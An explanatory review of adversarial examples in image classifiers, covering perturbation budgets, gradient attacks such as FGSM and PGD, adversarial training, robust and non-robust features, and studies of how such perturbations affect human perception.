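# Adversarial examples and non-semantic features: how texture, colour and background cues make image classifiers brittle

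## What adversarial examples are and which image cues are in question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier changes its answer, although a person would still give the original label. A classifier that fails on such inputs is called brittle. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dog", "truck" or "panda". Often the alteration is too slight for a person to notice, yet the classifier labels the original correctly and gives the altered copy an unrelated label, sometimes with high confidence. Other alterations, such as a shift in colour or a new background, are easy to see but do not change what the pictured object is.

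Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2013. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software rescales them to between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, every image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so an image x is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other collection often used in this research, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

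A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The second-to-last layer produces a vector h, the network's representation of the image. The final layer has a weight vector w_c for each class c, and the score for that class is the dot product w_c · h. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

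The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures the error of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on unaltered training data. To do this, it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight.

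An attacker also uses gradients, but to change the image while the weights stay fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry for every pixel value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient just as efficiently as the ones used in training.

### Measuring the size of a change

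An attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to an image, x, to produce the altered image x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ allowed under the stated norm.

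*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, set the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. But an attack can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in the direction that does most to mislead the classifier.

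With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by up to about 127 levels, or change every value equally by up to a little over two levels.

### The discovery, and how attacks find a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong label and used a general-purpose optimisation method to search for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network give that label. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every photograph in a set "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see.

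The damage depends on the direction of the change, not only on its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same researchers added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The perturbations that the search had tailored to the network were about one sixteenth as strong, yet they reduced its accuracy to zero.

They also found that a perturbation made for one model can fool another, which is called transfer. Perturbations made for one small digit classifier caused a second, of a different size, to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some perturbations also worked against networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. An accident in one network's weights would not carry over like this, so any account of adversarial examples has to explain transfer too.

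Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave almost linearly, so that a great many tiny changes add up to a large one. From this they derived an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value changes by the full budget, in whichever direction would raise the loss. The original illustration, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet classifies as a "gibbon" after the change. The budget in that example was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

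A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted it as their main attack. With xₜ for the image after t steps and α for the step size, the update rule is

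xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π, the projection, returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss; it is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.) For the ℓ∞ norm, projection just clips each value. Take the red value of 100 again, with a budget of eight levels and steps of two. The attack begins at a random point within the budget, say 103. If the gradient there is positive the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays at that limit unless the gradient changes sign. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.

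PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better, though a rare higher peak could still exist.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

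Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is intractable in general. Testing with real attacks gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause errors that a weaker one missed. Many defences looked strong for this reason until someone tested them properly. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, each run on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

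The main defence is adversarial training: training on inputs perturbed to raise the network's error as much as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and E is the average over images and their labels. In practice, for each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The strength of the inner attack matters. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues had cut the error on single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them, but Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets single-step training gave no protection against PGD.

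Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The origin of a perturbation also needs to be stated, because it affects accuracy. Under a 7-step attack, the network scored 50.0% when the attacker had its weights, 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with standard training.

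Defences have improved since then but remain incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from a model with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best is 62.12%, from a model with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. The best classifiers without such defences reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on unaltered ImageNet images.

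### The cues in question

One leading explanation for why a network responds to changes that mean nothing to a person is that it relies on evidence people disregard. A non-semantic cue is an image property that people do not regard as part of what makes an object what it is. The usual candidates are surface texture, fine detail, colour and background.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which texture and shape conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, while people mostly identify such pictures by shape. They use "texture" to mean a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which includes fur and skin but also a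 crowd of identical bottles.

Fine detail is informative even without larger structure. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks designed to use only evidence from small image patches. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, a BagNet placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This shows that the photographs contain useful information at that scale, but not how much an ordinary network depends on it.

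In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed only the colours of images. They shifted hue and saturation uniformly across each image and left brightness unchanged, so a green frog might turn purple but would keep its outline. Trying up to 1,000 random shifts per image reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

Image classifiers can identify an object from its background alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut photographs into object and background and recombined them. In one case, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled a background "insect" with the insect removed, but failed when the insect appeared against plain black. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, describe recognition software that identifies cows on an alpine pasture but misses or misnames them on a beach.

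Whether a cue is "non-semantic" is partly a matter of degree. People also use texture and colour, as Xiao and colleagues point out, though less than classifiers do. For a few classes, surface appearance is almost all that matters. A zebra without stripes, for example, is hard to tell from a horse.

### Two senses of "small"

A change to an image can be small in pixel values, so that it fits within a norm budget. A change can also be large in pixel values but seem unimportant to a person, who gives the image the same label as before. For example, a hue shift that turns a pure red pixel green moves two of its three values by 255 levels, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. Robustness within that budget therefore does not imply robustness to recolouring or new backgrounds, and Croce and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

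A change that is small in the eyes of a person can still be visible. An altered colour, for example, can leave the label intact but look odd. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate how modified images looked. The images came from six attacks that ignore norm budgets, three of which altered colours and three of which used image generators. None of the six produced changes that went unnoticed.

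The pixel budget is also flawed because changes within it do not always preserve an image's label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust network had misclassified under attack. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid. The human study was very small, but those 727 images make up about 7% of the full test set, which suggests that perfect robust accuracy at the usual budget is the wrong target.

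### Data, training or representation

The main dispute is over where the brittleness comes from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it comes from the data. On this account, photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive, and learning them makes a network both accurate and vulnerable. An adversarial example made for one network can then fool another because the two are likely to have learned the same patterns.

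Training may also explain the vulnerability. Standard training rewards correct answers on unaltered images and, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, does not require the classifier to resist attacks. A different procedure might produce a more robust classifier from the same photographs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look instead at the learned representation. Networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and a perturbation can alter several of them at once.

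The three views lead to different predictions. If the vulnerability comes from the data, standard training on suitably edited images should produce a robust network. If it comes from training, a new training procedure should do the same with unedited images. If it comes from the representation, successful perturbations should follow the pattern of overlap between features. More than one view can be true. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues call overlap sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes, and whether the answer for tiny pixel changes also holds for texture, colour and background.

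## Predictive, robust and meaningful to people: properties that come apart

All three explanations of brittleness refer to features, and a feature can have any of four properties. It may predict the label. It may still predict the label after the worst small perturbation. People may recognise it and use it themselves. It may also help determine the label, meaning that changing it in the scene would change the correct answer. The outline of a cat has all four properties, but other features may have only some of them.

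### Formal definitions

Ilyas and colleagues give exact definitions of prediction and robustness for a two-class task. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a single number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over D, the distribution that the images and their labels are drawn from. Without this scaling, doubling a feature would double its apparent usefulness.

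A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E is the average, as before. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. If a feature takes only the values +1 and −1 and matches the label on 90% of images, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The highest possible value is 1. A feature that usually has the wrong sign is informative too, because its negative, −f, is useful.

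A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the attacker may add to the image x, such as all those within 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and "inf" (the infimum) is the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image before the results are averaged. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

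In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the class that matches the sign of the total. Two features with the same ρ are equally useful for reducing the average error on unaltered images, even if only one is robust.

A feature's usefulness depends on the data distribution, so grass stops predicting cows in a collection of beach photographs. Its robustness depends on the size of the perturbation allowed. Neither formula refers to people or to what determines the label. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless describe non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans", but the claim that people can't understand them needs its own evidence.

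### Six cases

The table compares six features on the four properties. Its entries are rough judgements, and those on robustness assume perturbations of at most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Feature | Predicts the label | Survives a small perturbation | People use it | Helps determine the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cat | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Fine grain of fur | Yes | Often not | Somewhat | Partly |
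| Grass behind a cow | In many collections | Yes | Little | No |
| Hue of a lemon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Watermark | Only where it marks one class | Yes, if bold | No, though they can read it | No |
| Invisible high-frequency pattern | Sometimes | No | No | Depends on its origin |

Grass is a non-semantic cue for "cow", but it is robust to small perturbations. If a patch of grass has a red value of 80 and a green value of 140, an attacker with a budget of eight levels can raise the red to 88 and lower the green to 132, and the patch is still plainly green. A feature that measures how green the lower half of a picture is will therefore keep its correlation with "cow" under attack. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found a similar cue while preparing pictures of cats and dogs for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They removed photographs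 with large green lawns because almost all of them showed dogs. Adversarial training penalises reliance on features that small perturbations can reverse, so it does not directly penalise reliance on grass.

A network that relies on grass can be easy to attack, because robustness depends on the function the network uses to measure the grass. A small perturbation can barely change an image's average greenness, but a network might detect grass by the fine pattern of its blades, which a small perturbation could disrupt.

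A lemon's hue is robust for the same reason the grass is, but people do use it, for example to tell lemons from limes, although a lemon painted blue is still a lemon.

If one photo agency supplied all the horse pictures in a training set, its watermark predicts "horse" in that set and nowhere else. People can read the watermark but don't use it to identify a horse. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) mentions an extreme version, in which researchers added a single pixel to each CIFAR-10 image to indicate its class. Networks learned to classify by that pixel and ignored everything else. Such a pixel can be robust under the formal definition, although Dujmović and colleagues call it a non-robust feature. Turning a white pixel black is a change of 1.73 in the ℓ2 norm, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and of 255 levels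 in the ℓ∞ norm. The pixel would be fragile only under a budget that limits how many pixels may change rather than how much they change.

Unlike grass, fur is meaningful to people as part of the animal, but it is not always robust. Its fine grain consists of slight differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Where those differences are only a few levels, a perturbation that changes each pixel by up to eight levels can erase or reverse them.

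In a high-frequency pattern, brightness changes from one pixel to the next. People may be unable to see a faint one, whether it comes from something meaningful, such as whiskers, or something irrelevant, such as the camera.

### Goh's two constructions

To find out what useful non-robust features might look like, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied the simplest kind, linear features. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, a · x, divided by the standard deviation of that sum over the data. A perturbation then simply adds a term of its own, and the worst case splits into two parts:

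robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first part is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second part, ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a · x. The dual norm, ‖a‖∗, is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a · x. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the length of the weight vector a.

A feature is fragile when the attacker can move it much further than it normally varies. Suppose that two features each have a usefulness of 0.3 and a weight vector of length 1, and that the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. One measures a broad pattern whose standard deviation between images is 5. The attack lowers its usefulness by 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, to 0.2. The other measures a faint pattern with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attack lowers its usefulness by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, to −4.7.

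Goh plotted the usefulness and robustness of features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, a set of patterns ranging from broad patches to fine ripples that can be combined to form any image. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the high-frequency patterns were less robust and less useful. No single pattern was clearly useful and non-robust, so Goh built such features by combining patterns in two ways.

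An ensemble is a sum of many non-robust patterns, each nearly useless alone, with signs chosen so that each correlates positively with the correct class. If the patterns are sufficiently uncorrelated with one another, the sum is useful but still non-robust. Goh considers this kind of feature closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. For example, the robust feature from the example above, with a usefulness of 0.3, can be mixed with an equal amount of an unrelated pattern that predicts nothing and that the attack can move by 5. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.21, all of it from the robust part. Under attack, this falls to about −3.3 because the attacker can push the useless part against the correct label. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although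 the data contain no fragile evidence about the label.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that containments cannot explain their results. Networks that they trained on perturbed, relabelled images classified ordinary photographs correctly. If the features had been containments, the perturbation would have changed only the useless part and left the useful part paired with the wrong label. Goh agrees that the experiments distinguish the two constructions, but points out that no concise definition does so yet.

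### Fragile features tied to meaningful patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) sort features by the patterns they respond to. Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose. These parts may look meaningless on their own. Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to the robust features.

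The difference matters for fixing the problem because better photographs might remove type C features, but they cannot remove features that are part of the animal, such as a dog's nose.

To test for type B, Springer and colleagues trained a network to use only non-robust features, then tested it on images in which only robust features were informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would do no better than chance. For training, they perturbed each image toward a randomly chosen class and labelled it as that class. For each test image, they adjusted a random picture until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as a chosen photograph, then gave it the photograph's label.

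On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on four sets of these images, while an ordinary network scored between 56.3% and 79.9%. Some robust information could have leaked into the random labels, so a stricter version of the experiment gave all perturbed images of one class the label of one other class. Robust features then point to the wrong answer, so accuracy above chance has to come from type B. The network trained on this version scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%.

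Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above chance, but accuracy on ImageNet is twice chance, which is good evidence that type B features exist. Springer and colleagues regard these scores as lower bounds because the misleading robust features reduce accuracy. The result does not rule out type C features, and it depends on the assumption that the adjusted images contain no informative patterns beyond those the robust network uses.

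### What "irrelevant to people" can mean

A cue may be irrelevant to people because they cannot see it, because they see it but give it no weight, or because they give it too little weight to change their answer in ordinary conditions. Testing these possibilities requires different experiments.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the attack as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process both images and text, includes a user study in which people looked for perturbations among 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at eight. In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, each altered within 16 levels by one of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack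 and only about 30% of those from two others.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess the wrong label a network has given to a picture. They ran eight experiments with a total of 1,800 people recruited online. Five of the experiments used "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but that a network confidently labels as one. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no original label to preserve.

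People choosing between AlexNet's label and a random one picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. In another experiment, people chose among 48 labels, and 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone also tested perturbed digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner and computer models of objects with altered surfaces, and most people beat chance each time. They suggest that a network cannot distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier must always pick the best label it has.

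Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The 88% figure is the share of people who matched the network more often than chance, even if only slightly. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, two matches were enough, and people guessing at random would show about 45% agreement by this method. The average person matched the network on only 10.1% of the pictures, against a chance rate of 2.1%. For the perturbed digits, average agreement was 16%, against a chance rate of 11.1%.

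They then ran five experiments of their own. In one, people chose among four labels that all suited the picture's superficial look. For an orange curve that a network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. In another experiment, people did no better than chance on static-like images made to fool two ImageNet networks. People can evidently pick up some of the colours and shapes behind a network's answer, but they seldom reach the same answer from these without help from the list of options.

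The two groups also disagree about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss a perturbation like the panda's because their eyes cannot resolve it, which would reveal little about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same method produced some images that people could decipher and others that they could not. Changes of colour or pose are also easy to see and still fool networks. Poor acuity could explain why people ignore a very faint pattern, but people also ignore watermarks that they can see.

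### Perturbations that shift people's answers

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool networks also influence people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once and let pixel values change by up to 32 levels. Each network had an added layer that imitates the eye's blurring. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at that speed even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up.

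The control used the same perturbation flipped upside down, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither option was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". All three groups chose the targeted class more than half the time, a preference that loss of image quality alone would not produce.

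The effect was modest. Accuracy fell by less than 10%, according to Dujmović and colleagues, and people with unlimited time generally still named the original class.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the perturbation budget to between 2 and 16 levels. One of their experiments has the same design and group sizes as Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, so it should not count as a separate confirmation. In the most informative of the new experiments, 389 people compared two altered copies of one picture, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Sometimes they had to say which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck, even if the picture showed an omelette.

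People's choices went in the predicted direction about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the sharper or less distorted copy. At a perturbation budget of two levels, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. Such patterns therefore do influence people, but far less than they influence the network.

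People's responses also depended on the type of network used to make the perturbations. Convolutional networks analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts directly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people perturbations from both types side by side, people more often chose the self-attention version as looking more like the target class. Those perturbations had stronger edges, and people's preference rose slightly with edge strength (a correlation of 0.16).

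The effect was much larger when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories. In the main results, the perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 30, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. Random noise of that size does not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

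Perturbations generated with a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When these perturbations were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the same limit on how much the picture could change, had no such effect. Perturbations still had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a similarly trained network.

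A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two photographs, but spread evenly, it still changes every colour value by about 20 levels. If most people see a frog where there used to be a dog, the image is no longer an adversarial example. The same problem arises at the standard budget, where *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%.

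*L-WISE* (2024) used adversarially trained networks to strengthen the features of the correct category in animal pictures, and people classified the altered pictures more accurately. Conventional adjustments of lighting and contrast gave no such gain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares models of brain activity built on robust and standard networks, testing them against scans of people viewing photographs. Tiny targeted perturbations changed the models' responses in brain-like ways only when the underlying network was robust. The study had no recordings of brain responses to the perturbed images.

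These results support a link between robust features and the ones people use, at least for animals and other familiar categories. The two still differ in some cases. Grass in the background, for example, can be a robust feature for classifying cows, though people don't rely on it to recognise one.

### Noise, artefact or knowledge that people lack

A feature that predicts the label but that people don't use could reflect a flaw in the network or a gap in human perception. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that some of these features may be artefacts and others real knowledge. Buckner accepts that adversarial examples are not due only to noise, the chance patterns a network memorises from its training set, which researchers first blamed. Such patterns would not help to classify new photographs. But a pattern that does help with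 prediction may still not be a property of the object.

An artefact, in this sense, is a pattern that the method of observation introduces. A lens flare shows where the light source is, but its row of bright discs is not in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden step, it overshoots beside the step. The overshoot shows where the step is but makes it look taller than it is. Buckner suspects that the layers of a network can create useful artefacts of this kind.

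Other features may be real but inaccessible to people. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so they may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to a person. Those contrasts could be essential to explaining a mating display. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well because it detects complex patterns, spread along the whole protein chain, that people cannot grasp.

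The riddle in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet only "green" seems a sound basis for predicting the next one. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people's sense of which things are alike, favouring similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This gives some reason to trust human categories, but it does not rule out other categories that predict just as well, and Buckner thinks networks may have found some of them.

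Buckner proposes telling artefacts from knowledge by first classifying the features and tracing what produces each kind. Goh's constructions, containments and ensembles, are a start. Buckner would discard containments, since the robust feature inside them predicts the same thing better, but might keep ensembles as something like a texture. Buckner calls ensembles robust, although Goh's are non-robust. Researchers could also train very different models on the same data and place more trust in features that recur. Finally, they could change a feature and see whether the thing it is supposed to indicate changes too.

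Each test has a weakness. Buckner concedes that comparing models works only if researchers know which design choices produce which features. Comparison also cannot expose a flaw in the data, such as a watermark, because every model trained on the same pictures would learn to use it. Intervention would catch the watermark, but it would also reject cues that people rely on, such as fur, because shaving a cat does not change what animal it is. Buckner allows that this requirement may be too strict for some sciences. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

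Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, but the formal definition does not require this. For example, the texture of a dog's nose, a type B feature in Springer and colleagues' terms, can be fragile under attack. It is still an ordinary part of the dog that people can perceive, not an artefact of the network, though they rarely need it to recognise a dog.

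## How many weak cues add up to a changed answer

In Goh's ensembles, patterns that barely predict the label individually predict it well when combined. Small changes to an image can add up in the same way.

### The linear explanation

The score of a two-class linear classifier is w · x, where w is the list of weights, and its sign gives the class. After a perturbation δ, the score becomes

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

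To lower the score as far as an ℓ∞ budget allows, an attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, all by the full ε. The score then falls by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. This formula is the core of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The budget for each pixel value stays the same as n grows, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003, while changing all 3,072 moves it by about 0.96.

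Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out. If every value goes up or down by ε at random, and all weights have the same absolute size, the score typically changes by ε · m · √n. In this example that is about 0.017, 55 times smaller than the change from the tailored perturbation.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. Their model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s from MNIST and 99% after a perturbation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

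They argued that deep networks have the same weakness. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Designers favour such nearly linear parts because they make training easier. They also used this argument to explain transfer, reasoning that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so one direction of change harms them all. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network was also compared with an RBF network, a much less linear model whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When both of these were wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

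### Where the linear explanation falls short

The formula leaves out the size of the original score, w · x. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that this score also grows with the number of inputs if the weights and pixel values keep the same typical sizes. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size, with an error rate of 2.7% in both cases. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, so having 50 times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

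They also built a task with 10,000 inputs on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the two.

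Tanay and Griffin instead blame adversarial examples on directions in which the data hardly vary. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction with little effect on accuracy, and it then passes very close to the data. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the points. They attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, meaning that the boundary tilts to fit chance patterns in the training set.

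Deep ReLU networks raise a further problem because they are linear only in pieces, and the gradient changes from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every such change along a straight line between two images. The line from an image to a version perturbed by the fast gradient sign method crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

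Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along such lines than ordinary networks. They were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether linearity helps cause robustness or results from it.

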